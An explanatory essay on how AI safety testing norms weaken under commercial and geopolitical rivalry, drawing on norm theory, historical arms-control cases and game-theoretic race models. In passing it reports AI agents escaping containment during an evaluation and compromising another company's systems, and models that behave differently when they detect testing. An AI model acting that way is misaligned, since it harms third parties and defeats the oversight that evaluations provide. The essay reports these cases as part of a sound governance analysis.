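# How AI safety standards and testing weaken under geopolitical competition

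## What AI safety norms are, and what counts as erosion

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how the developers of advanced AI, and the governments that oversee them, should keep the technology from causing serious harm. Under the best-known norms, developers should test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, and add safeguards or hold a model back if the results are alarming. Governments and companies wrote down most of the current norms from 2023 onwards. Few are legally binding, and they apply to companies and states that compete with one another.

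It can be hard to say when such a norm has weakened. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, the halt was to last while the government implemented a new executive order, and the centre kept testing models internally. In November Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its assessments. A critic could call this erosion because the public lost its main official source on what leading models can do. A defender could call it a step in reforming testing, or justified secrecy, because a detailed account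 of a model's skill at cyberattacks also helps attackers.

### Norms, standards and tests

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Because the expectation must be shared, nobody can create a norm just by announcing it, as Finnemore (2017) points out in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*. US officials argued that states should not hack foreign companies for commercial gain, but a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 members agreed.

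Finnemore also separates norms from principles. A principle states a goal and often leaves open who has to do what. "AI should be safe" is a principle. "Before release, a company that builds a frontier model tests whether it could help someone make biological weapons" specifies who does what, and it is a norm if enough of the relevant companies and governments accept it. (A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time.) Governments often find principles easier to agree on because they can fudge what a principle requires. Laws also differ from norms. A law can put the power of the state behind a norm, but signing a treaty does not prove that a government shares the belief behind it. Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia, which is a party to the convention on eliminating discrimination against women.

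Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so the evidence for a norm has to come from how people react. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) look for disapproval when someone breaks a norm, and for the excuses the violator offers. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, the explanation showed that a norm against mines was taking hold. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the US centre had stopped publishing, which by the same reasoning is evidence that at least some people had come to expect its reports.

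A technical standard is narrower than a norm. It is a specification, agreed and published by a recognised body, for how to build, test or manage a system. A testing body, such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute, evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. An evaluation regime consists of the tests, the bodies that run them, their access to models, and the rules on what follows from the results.

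The Associated Press compares AI safety with car safety. The US road-safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. Car safety therefore has an agreed way to test, an agency that does the testing, and a rule about what follows. Each of these is weaker in AI. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) act in the real world. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

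Where the law does not specify what a developer must do after a test, the response depends on the company's own promises. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the field with guidance from more than 100 experts, describe these promises as if-then commitments. For instance, a developer might promise that if a model could meaningfully help a novice create and use a biological or chemical weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor it in real time. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers publish these thresholds in a policy called a safety framework.

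These promises have had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. However, the companies ran those tests themselves and also decided what the results required.

### What existed at the end of 2024

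Two summits produced the main international texts. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments signed a declaration that acknowledged serious risks from frontier AI. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Neither text was binding. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) dismisses much of this as "summit pageantry". She applies a demanding standard, a binding agreement to pause high-risk development, and concedes that the Bletchley declaration was never meant to create enforceable rules. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also made voluntary pledges, through an industry alliance.

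Safety frameworks were still rare at the end of 2024. The number of companies with one more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, which implies that only about five had one when the year began. At that point, developers had not yet done most of what they had promised at Seoul.

The first government testing bodies were also new. The US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's earlier name) was part of the Commerce Department, and Britain had its own AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Neither had regulatory powers, and both depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

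Binding law was mostly European. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024 with requirements on transparency, copyright and safety for general-purpose models, but the code of practice explaining how developers can meet them came only in 2025. The Council of Europe had also agreed a legally binding treaty on AI and human rights, though Csernatoni found that it lacks a robust mechanism for reporting or enforcing compliance. A joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, was developing technical standards, as were the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The US standards agency, NIST, had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

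Nearly everything on this list was new and depended on goodwill. Finnemore warns that failure may be the most common fate of new norms, so some of what looks like erosion after 2024 may be norms that never took hold. The list has also grown, and a count of documents alone would suggest that AI safety norms were getting stronger. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice by December 2025, and California has passed a law that sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks.

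### Four measures of erosion

Erosion is a lasting loss in what a norm demands, how far actors obey it, or what a breach costs, without an equivalent replacement. Four measures help to detect it:

- What the norm demands: which tests, on which models, and what the developer must do about a bad result. A careful reader can often judge this by comparing two versions of a text.
- How far actors obey it. This takes evidence from outside the company, and there is little. In their 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of safety frameworks, and they cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies kept some promises much better than others.
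- Whether outsiders can see a breach. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August 2026. The public cannot tell whether a company has departed from a text that the public cannot read.
- What a breach costs. The cost may be a fine, a blocked release, a lost contract or a week of bad press. For most of the 2024 inventory it was only the last of these.

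The definition leaves out visibility to outsiders because secrecy can be legitimate. But a company faces few consequences for a breach that outsiders can't see, so prolonged secrecy tends to weaken the deterrent against breaches, even if no one intends it to.

It also matters which norm is being examined. Finnemore and Sikkink complain that scholars discuss "sovereignty" as if it were a single norm when it is a collection of them, and the same mistake is easy to make with "AI testing." The term covers four expectations: that developers give a government body access to their models, that the body tests them, that it publishes its findings, and that someone acts on those findings. The June halt ended publication but, as far as anyone has reported, left access and testing in place. The expectation that someone would act on the findings was already weak.

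The norm of publication, then, had lapsed completely, and by November the lapse had lasted five months. A replacement may be coming. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It says they also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping to the accord. The committee will not give the public what the government's reports did unless it publishes its findings. The evidence so far seems to show that the norm of publication has eroded, but not that government testing has.

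### Adaptation, replacement and repeal

Norms often change without eroding. An invented developer, Norvale, can illustrate the difference. It has promised to give outside biologists two weeks with each new model before release and to publish what they find.

Suppose that after two years every new model gets full marks on the biologists' question set, so Norvale replaces the questions with harder laboratory tasks. This is adaptation, since the promise is as demanding as before even though its text has changed a good deal. Finnemore regards this as normal because people refine what a norm means each time they apply it to a new situation.

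Suppose instead that a new law requires a government laboratory to run the same tests, publish the results and fine Norvale if it releases a dangerous model. If Norvale then deletes its own promise as redundant, the change is replacement rather than erosion. Someone who read only the company's policy would see a safety commitment disappear, even though the norm now does at least as well on every measure.

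Norvale could instead choose open repeal, announcing, with a date and its reasons, that it will no longer admit outside biologists. The loss of safety may be large, but everyone knows about it and knows whom to blame. The wider norm may grow stronger if Norvale's rivals condemn the decision and keep testing, but it erodes if they follow Norvale.

The last case is erosion, and it is the hardest of these changes to notice. Norvale keeps the promise on its website but cuts the two weeks to three days, gives the biologists an older version of the model, and reduces the published findings to one sentence.

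In practice, adaptation and erosion are often hard to tell apart, because a company that weakens a test will usually present the change as an improvement. It helps to ask whether the new rule would stop a model that the old rule would have stopped. If it would not, and nothing else would either, the change is erosion, regardless of how the company describes it.

A change of wording alone is therefore weak evidence of erosion. The American and British testing bodies both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, but that does not show which models they test or how well. Companies have also revised their safety frameworks since 2024, and a sentence missing from a revised framework is a reason to check what the company did afterward.

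A norm can also come to protect people less while its text stays the same. Some rules apply only to models that took more than a set amount of computing power to train. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, so a capable model might stay under a limit it would once have exceeded. They also report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in each. A rule that requires testing can then provide less protection than it did before.

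### Competition between firms and between states

Firms compete for customers, investors and staff. A company that holds a model back for another month of tests risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, while many of the harms the delay might prevent would fall on other people. States compete for economic and strategic advantage. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for governments, in which a government may hesitate to slow its own developers if it perceives that other countries are not adopting comparable measures. This can happen even when the perception is wrong. Much of this rivalry is between the United States and China, which produced about 65% and 24% of the notable AI models of 2024, by a count that Bengio and colleagues cite.

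Competition between countries and competition between companies intensify each other. A government that regards its AI companies as a national asset has a motive to impose fewer rules on them, and the companies can then defend a hurried release as a service to the country. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran the tests. The race between companies also produces AI with new abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, which give each government more reason to worry about what the other side's companies will build next. Companies can also move to countries with looser rules, which makes any one government more reluctant to tighten its own.

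Competition between domestic companies and competition between countries call for different remedies. A national law that binds every developer removes much of the disadvantage a careful company faces against domestic rivals. But it doesn't bind competitors abroad, and it may make the government more afraid of falling behind them.

Competition does not always weaken norms. The "arms race" in Csernatoni's title is partly a race to write rules first, in the hope that other countries will copy them, as the EU hoped they would copy the AI Act. Companies do not always want less testing, either. OpenAI argued for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities, perhaps partly for commercial reasons. The Hindustan Times article cites analysts who thought companies might come to fear that security officials would delay their releases. A civilian testing body that OpenAI already worked with could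 look like the safer choice.

Other changes may have little to do with either kind of competition. Some officials saw the June halt as an attempt by the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. If they were right, the halt was mainly a dispute over authority within one government.

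## Conditions under which norms weaken or hold

Rivals have a motive to break almost any norm that restrains them, yet some of these norms last for decades. Political scientists who study international relations have done most of the research on why others weaken. The field is fairly young, and researchers still disagree about whether norms die at all.

### How a norm spreads, and who has to accept it

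Most of this research starts from a life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink described in 1998. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. If enough governments adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and many others follow quickly, because they want to conform, to look legitimate or to think well of themselves. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Women's suffrage followed this pattern: the first 20 states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely tips before a third of all states have accepted it, though they concede that nobody has a good theory of why tipping happens.

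Which states accept the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the support of the countries that make and use them. For frontier AI, the critical states are presumably the United States and China, so a third of the world's governments could accept a safety norm and it could still protect few people. Critical states don't all have to agree, however. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

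The norm life cycle has no stage for decline. Later researchers added one, mostly by studying norms that governments had already widely accepted. AI safety norms are probably not yet that widely accepted, so what follows may overstate how well they would resist pressure.

### Violations that nobody punishes

Panke and Petersohn (2012) trace the decline of norms to violations that go unpunished. When other states see one state break a norm and get away with it, some of them do the same. The norm has disappeared once states no longer describe the new practice as a breach.

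On this account, how fast a norm declines depends on how precise it is and how quickly the conditions around it change. A vague norm in stable conditions tends to weaken gradually, because states can keep stretching its meaning. A precise norm is harder to stretch, so if conditions change suddenly, states may have to choose between keeping it and dropping it, and it can collapse quickly.

Punishing a violator also hurts the punisher, which helps explain why so many violations go unpunished. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, simulated this problem on a computer in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Twenty players had repeated chances to cheat. When one cheated, that player gained 3 points and every other player lost 1. Anyone who saw the cheating could punish it, in which case the cheater lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Strategies that scored well became more common in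 the next generation. Since each player did better by leaving the punishment to others, the willingness to punish tended to fall, and cheating then spread.

Axelrod next let players punish anyone who had seen cheating and ignored it. With this second rule, which he called a metanorm, the norm against cheating held in all five of his runs. But José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005 and found that running it longer or slightly changing its settings could produce the opposite result. Axelrod's simulation is better read as an illustration of the problem than as evidence that metanorms solve it.

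The same problem could easily arise with AI. A government that criticises a developer for skipping a promised test may lose investment or annoy an ally, and there is little sign that other governments would object if it said nothing.

### Powerful challengers

Punishment is hardest when the violator is powerful. The United States was the most important supporter of the norm against torture before the attacks of September 2001. In his thesis *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) argues that members of the Bush administration then set out to revise the norm by presenting torture as a necessary tool against terrorism, and that many Americans came to accept this. He thought further torture by liberal states might cause a worldwide crisis for the norm. In a 2009 article developed from the thesis, he added that any public challenge weakens a norm somewhat, even if its defenders win.

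In *Death to Norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, welcomed McKeown's theory but doubted the evidence for it. McKeown relied heavily on the American public's apathy, whereas Carpenter thought other governments' reactions were a better indicator. She also pointed out that a violation might damage the violator's moral standing and leave the norm much as it was.

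Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, examined those international reactions and found that no state withdrew from any of the three main treaties against torture. Before 2000, few governments had objected when others joined the UN convention with reservations that undermined it, but 26 did so afterwards. There was also some contrary evidence, since ten of the 40 or so countries that joined the convention after 2000 refused to recognise the authority of the committee that monitors it, a higher proportion than before.

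The norm against torture weakened most clearly among America's partners. About 40 governments actively helped the CIA run its secret detention programme, and those that did appear to have committed more human rights abuses afterwards, especially where domestic legal protections were weak. States with strong legal protections more often defended the norm. This suggests that a powerful challenger does not weaken a norm everywhere. If the United States gave up an AI testing norm, partners with no testing law of their own might be the most likely to follow. But the norm against torture was old and backed by detailed law, and AI safety norms have much less support of that kind.

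### Disputing how a norm applies, or whether it should exist

The Bush administration publicly insisted that it did not torture, but argued over what counted as torture and which prisoners the Geneva Conventions protected. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) distinguishes disputes like these about a norm's application (whether it covers a particular situation and what it requires there) from disputes about its validity (whether people should have to follow it at all). It argues that disputes over application are normal and often strengthen a norm by clarifying it, while disputes over validity tend to weaken it over time.

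One example is the responsibility to protect, a norm under which other countries should step in if a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. After a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military rulers refused foreign aid, France's foreign minister said the norm applied. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute clarified that the norm generally does not cover natural disasters unless the government is itself responsible for massive harm to its people.

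The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and for some years governments argued mainly about its exceptions, such as whether Japan's hunts were really scientific. From the 1990s, whaling states and their allies increasingly attacked the ban itself as Western interference in how other people ate and used their resources. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann partly blame the ban's supporters, because American threats of sanctions and activists' confrontations with whaling ships made whaling a matter of national principle even though it no longer mattered much economically. The commission also had no body to settle disputes, and it could change its rules only with a three-quarters majority. Whaling had not risen dramatically when Deitelhoff and Zimmermann wrote, but Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting.

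*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), a later and larger study, supports the general pattern but adds that a dispute over application should not become permanent. In the book's recent cases, disputes moved from application to validity when challengers thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In its historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered.

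It can be difficult to tell whether an actor is disputing a norm's application or its validity, because an actor that wants to end a norm may prefer to argue about its details. Schmidt and Sikkink think the United States did this when its lawyers claimed that the president could authorise torture, although the core of the norm against torture is that it allows no exceptions. An AI developer disputes application if it argues that a biological-weapons test is unsuitable for a small translation model, but disputes validity if it argues that no developer should wait for test results while a foreign rival does not.

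In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) dispute many claims that norms have died. They re-examined four supposedly dead or dying norms: those against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm of formally declaring war. They found that states had modified or replaced these norms, or that the norms had become obsolete. They argue that norms are resilient because related norms support them, and that even widespread violation does not prove a norm has died.

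Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Percy and Sandholtz say that a norm dies only if it ceases to exist in any form. A norm can survive by that standard and protect hardly anyone, so it seems more useful to ask whether an AI safety norm has eroded than whether it has died.

### Normalisation of deviance

A norm can also weaken without anyone disputing it or knowingly breaking it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the January 1986 space shuttle disaster. The term describes how an organisation comes to treat a departure from its safety rules as normal because nothing has gone wrong so far.

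The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. After earlier flights, engineers found that the gas had eroded some of these seals, and they documented the damage openly. But the shuttle kept returning safely, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. The launch had already been delayed several times. Managers would normally have had to show that the launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. The managers went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

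Vaughan argues that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, because over years of decisions they had come to see eroded seals as an acceptable risk.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this idea to AI companies. They draw on Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and describe four mechanisms:

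- Production pressure, which in AI comes from both commercial and national rivalry, makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success gives false assurance. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, it may conclude that both the model and the tests were good enough, and demand less evidence for the next one.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. This needs no deliberate concealment, since a safety team and a product team may simply report to different managers.
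- Independent oversight erodes as overseers come to trust and depend on the organisations they oversee. AI developers already oversee themselves to a large extent.

If the paper is right, a developer could complete every step in its safety framework and still become less safe. But this is a self-described conceptual paper that argues from analogy and contains no measurements. It acknowledges that companies' revisions to their safety policies are also consistent with organisations learning from experience. Its three cases are all well-documented disasters, so they can show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. The paper also treats companies and states as much the same, although they face different pressures.

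The paper cites one alarming event, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another company's systems. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but it does not show that earlier uneventful releases had made OpenAI complacent.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two explanations apart. If companies are learning, changes to their policies should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the policies should become more permissive over time. This test could mislead, because a rival's release may also provide new information about what AI can do.

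### Three security norms under rivalry

The interwar limits on submarine warfare were precise, but they collapsed. In the First World War, German submarines had sunk merchant ships without warning. A 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. The main naval powers, including Germany, had all accepted these rules by 1939.

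Following the rule was dangerous, however, because a surfaced submarine was vulnerable to armed merchant ships. It also had little room for survivors and few sailors to spare for a captured vessel. A German submarine sank the British liner Athenia without warning on the first day of Britain's war, and Germany removed its restrictions in stages over the following months. Britain introduced its own sink-on-sight zones in 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*, the order drew on an existing plan, so retaliation does not fully explain it.

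The submarine's military value doesn't fully explain the collapse either. People condemned both submarines and poison gas as barbaric in the First World War, but only the attempts to ban gas succeeded. A talk abstract published by Princeton SPIA attributes the difference to how governments used and talked about each weapon during the war, and to the later campaigns against gas.

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the 1936 protocol. It did not base his sentence on those violations, because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways. The rule survived in law, which supports Percy and Sandholtz. But the sailors it was meant to protect had lost most of that protection years earlier, which is closer to what Panke and Petersohn mean by a norm disappearing.

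The Biological Weapons Convention has the opposite weakness, since a state can break it undetected. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, such as vaccines, and sets no numerical limits, so an outsider may struggle to tell a permitted laboratory from a forbidden one. It also does not provide for routine inspections.

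The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions, but a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. Governments later spent several years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no verification system.

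The Soviet government never claimed a right to biological weapons, and its secrecy probably limited the damage to the norm against them, because other states could not easily copy a breach they couldn't confirm. Carpenter argues similarly about torture and targeted killing, that denying a violation may harm a norm less than openly claiming a right to commit it. But secrecy also let the Soviet programme continue for two decades. A secret breach of an AI testing norm could likewise leave the norm's reputation intact while removing the protection it gives the public.

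The norm against using nuclear weapons has held the longest. No state has used one in war since August 1945, despite intense rivalry and several crises. The norm has an unusually clear boundary, because a nuclear explosion in war is obvious and hard to present as anything else. A violation might also bring nuclear retaliation, a far harsher punishment than states face for breaking most norms.

Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The United States didn't use them again while it was the only country that had them, until 1949, or later in Vietnam, where it lost to an opponent that had none. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues that a taboo developed that made nuclear use seem unthinkable to many leaders. Leaders could also fight with conventional weapons instead. But when Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans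 in 2015 about a hypothetical war with Iran, a majority approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save American soldiers' lives. The taboo may therefore be weaker among the public than the long record of non-use suggests, and its effect is hard to separate from that of deterrence.

### Six conditions

Three cases can't show how much each condition matters, but six of them recur in the research and in this history:

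- Precision. A precise norm makes a breach easier to recognise. It can also be brittle, as the submarine rules were, if following it becomes very costly.
- Visibility of breaches. Open breaches invite punishment, and they invite imitation if no punishment follows. Hidden breaches spread less easily but can last for decades.
- Cost of breach. Someone has to be willing to impose the cost, which is least likely when the violator is powerful or punishment is expensive.
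- A powerful challenger. The danger is greatest when the challenger disputes the norm's validity and has partners whose own laws are weak.
- Speed of change. A war or a new technology can raise the benefits of breaking a norm faster than governments can revise it.
- An available substitute. A norm is easier to keep if actors can get what they want without breaking it. Leaders who had effective conventional weapons had less need of nuclear ones, and a developer with a quick and equally demanding test has less reason to skip the slow one.

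## How capability gains change the incentive to defect

The speed of change matters especially for AI because each new generation of models can alter what a developer gains by breaking a safety norm. More capable models usually make a breach more profitable, but they can also make it more dangerous, including for the developer that commits it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, helps show when each effect is likely to be stronger.

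### A repeated game between two developers

Suppose that Norvale, the invented developer, has a single rival called Halden, and that both have promised a month of safety testing before every release. In each round both companies release a model, and each either complies or defects by skipping the tests. There are four possible payoffs:

- R, for each developer, if both comply
- T, for a developer that defects alone and so reaches customers a month early
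- P, for each developer, if both defect
- S, for a developer that complies while its rival defects

If each developer gains most by defecting while the other complies, less if both comply, less still if both defect, and least by complying while the other defects, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is played only once, each developer has a reason to defect whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both complied than if both defected.

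If the developers expect to play again, a threat can keep them to their promise. Suppose each will comply until the other defects, and will then defect in every later round. The strength of this threat depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a developer values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. A developer that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that defects gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as defecting when

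δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If R is 3, P is 1 and T is 4, compliance is stable as long as δ is at least 1/3. If a capability gain raises T to 9, δ must be at least 0.75. A developer with a δ of 0.6 would keep its promise before the gain and break it afterward, even though its patience and the text of the promise are the same.

A capability gain makes defection more attractive relative to cooperation only if it favours a developer that defects alone. If better models doubled every payoff, the condition under which a developer gains by defecting would stay the same.

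Halden may also notice a breach only after k rounds. Norvale then collects T in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The required values of δ rise to about 0.58 and 0.87 for k = 2, and to about 0.76 and 0.93 for k = 4. The delay k should also include the time Halden needs to catch up, since discovering the breach does little good if Halden can't build a comparable model for another three rounds.

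Permanent retaliation is an extreme assumption, because a single mistaken accusation would end compliance permanently. But shorter retaliation deters less. Norvale loses 2 points, the difference between R and P, in each round of retaliation. When T is 4, a breach gains 1 point, and one round of retaliation deters any developer with a δ of at least 0.5. When T is 9, a breach gains 6 points, and three rounds would not deter even a very patient developer. Halden also loses 2 points in each round, so it has more reason to ignore the breach as the retaliation needed to deter one gets longer. Axelrod's simulation illustrated this problem.

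### Why a possible decisive lead lowers δ

The threat of retaliation deters defection only if there may be later rounds. If one developer might soon gain a lead so large that the other could never catch up or retaliate, each has to multiply its discount factor, δ, by the chance that the contest will continue. A developer with a δ of 0.9 that sees a 20% chance of the contest ending in each round has an effective δ of 0.72, which is below the 0.75 it would need to keep cooperating when T is 9.

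A possible decisive lead probably raises T as well, because defecting might win it. Both changes favor defection, so compliance could break down quickly once developers believe the contest is nearly over. A false belief that the next model will settle the contest has the same effect.

### When danger removes the temptation

The example has so far assumed that defecting carries no danger for the defector. Suppose instead that an untested model might cause a disaster, and that Norvale's expected loss from defecting alone is 6 points. T then falls from 9 to 3, the same as R, so Norvale no longer gains by defecting alone, and the capability gain has made the norm easier to keep.

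This works only if Norvale believes in the danger. An expected loss of 6 could be a 10% chance of losing 60 points. If Halden's managers put the chance at 1%, their expected loss is 0.6 and their T is 8.4, so they need a δ of about 0.73, almost as high as with no danger. Two developers with the same model and the same test results can therefore have quite different incentives.

The incentive to defect also depends on who suffers the harm. If a disaster would do 6 points of harm worldwide but only 1 point would fall on Norvale, its T is 8 and it needs a δ of about 0.71. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that there is a real gap between who is exposed to harm and who is responsible for preventing it. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but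 assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other governance bodies.

Even a developer that fully believes in the danger may race if it expects its rival to race anyway. If S is 0 and Halden is certain to defect, Norvale gets 0 by complying and 1 by defecting. If Halden's defection also creates an expected loss of 6 for both companies, Norvale gets −6 by complying and −5 by defecting. It still defects, and would do so even if the loss were 600. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In that model, when the catastrophe is shared and the first to finish gains a large advantage, the players race however large the catastrophe would be.

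In the simple example, this happens because Norvale's choice doesn't affect the danger. If a second untested model added more than 1 point to Norvale's expected loss, Norvale would comply even if its rival were certain to defect. So whether danger restrains a developer depends on both the total danger and how much of it the developer's own decision adds.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

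Repeated games are a good model for a norm that developers have to follow at every release. Other researchers have modelled a single race to build a transformative technology, in which nobody can retaliate. The best-known of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In this model, n teams compete. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster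 when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the reasoning is short. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the other teams are just as safe as it is. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, and this gives

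s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risks. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader that is far ahead can afford to be careful, and one that is barely ahead can't. These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

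| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, more enmity always increases the danger, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because a larger field makes it more likely that the winner will be a strong team with little need to take risks. The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which surprised the three authors. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and e.

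µ does not measure how powerful the AI is. It measures how much a team's ability matters to the result compared with skipping precautions. As µ approaches 0, teams take no precautions at all. So a race between teams of nearly equal ability is especially dangerous.

These results depend on the assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins, the race happens only once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the teams can't make an agreement or punish anyone who breaks it. Applying the result on information directly to policy could mislead, because sharing information may increase danger in a single race but still be essential to detecting breaches of an agreement in a repeated one. Armstrong and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

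### Adding luck to the race

The strongest team doesn't always win a real technology race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the earlier model but lets luck affect the outcome. In its model, two states compete, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. When m is 0, each state has an even chance regardless of performance. A performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65% chance of winning when m is 6, and about 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the two-team version of the earlier one.

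Researchers have found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Each state then has a strong reason to cut safety. When luck plays a large part, skipping precautions does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states remain careful. If AI research becomes more predictable, so that investment reliably produces better models, this result suggests that the temptation to skip tests will grow even if the prize does not.

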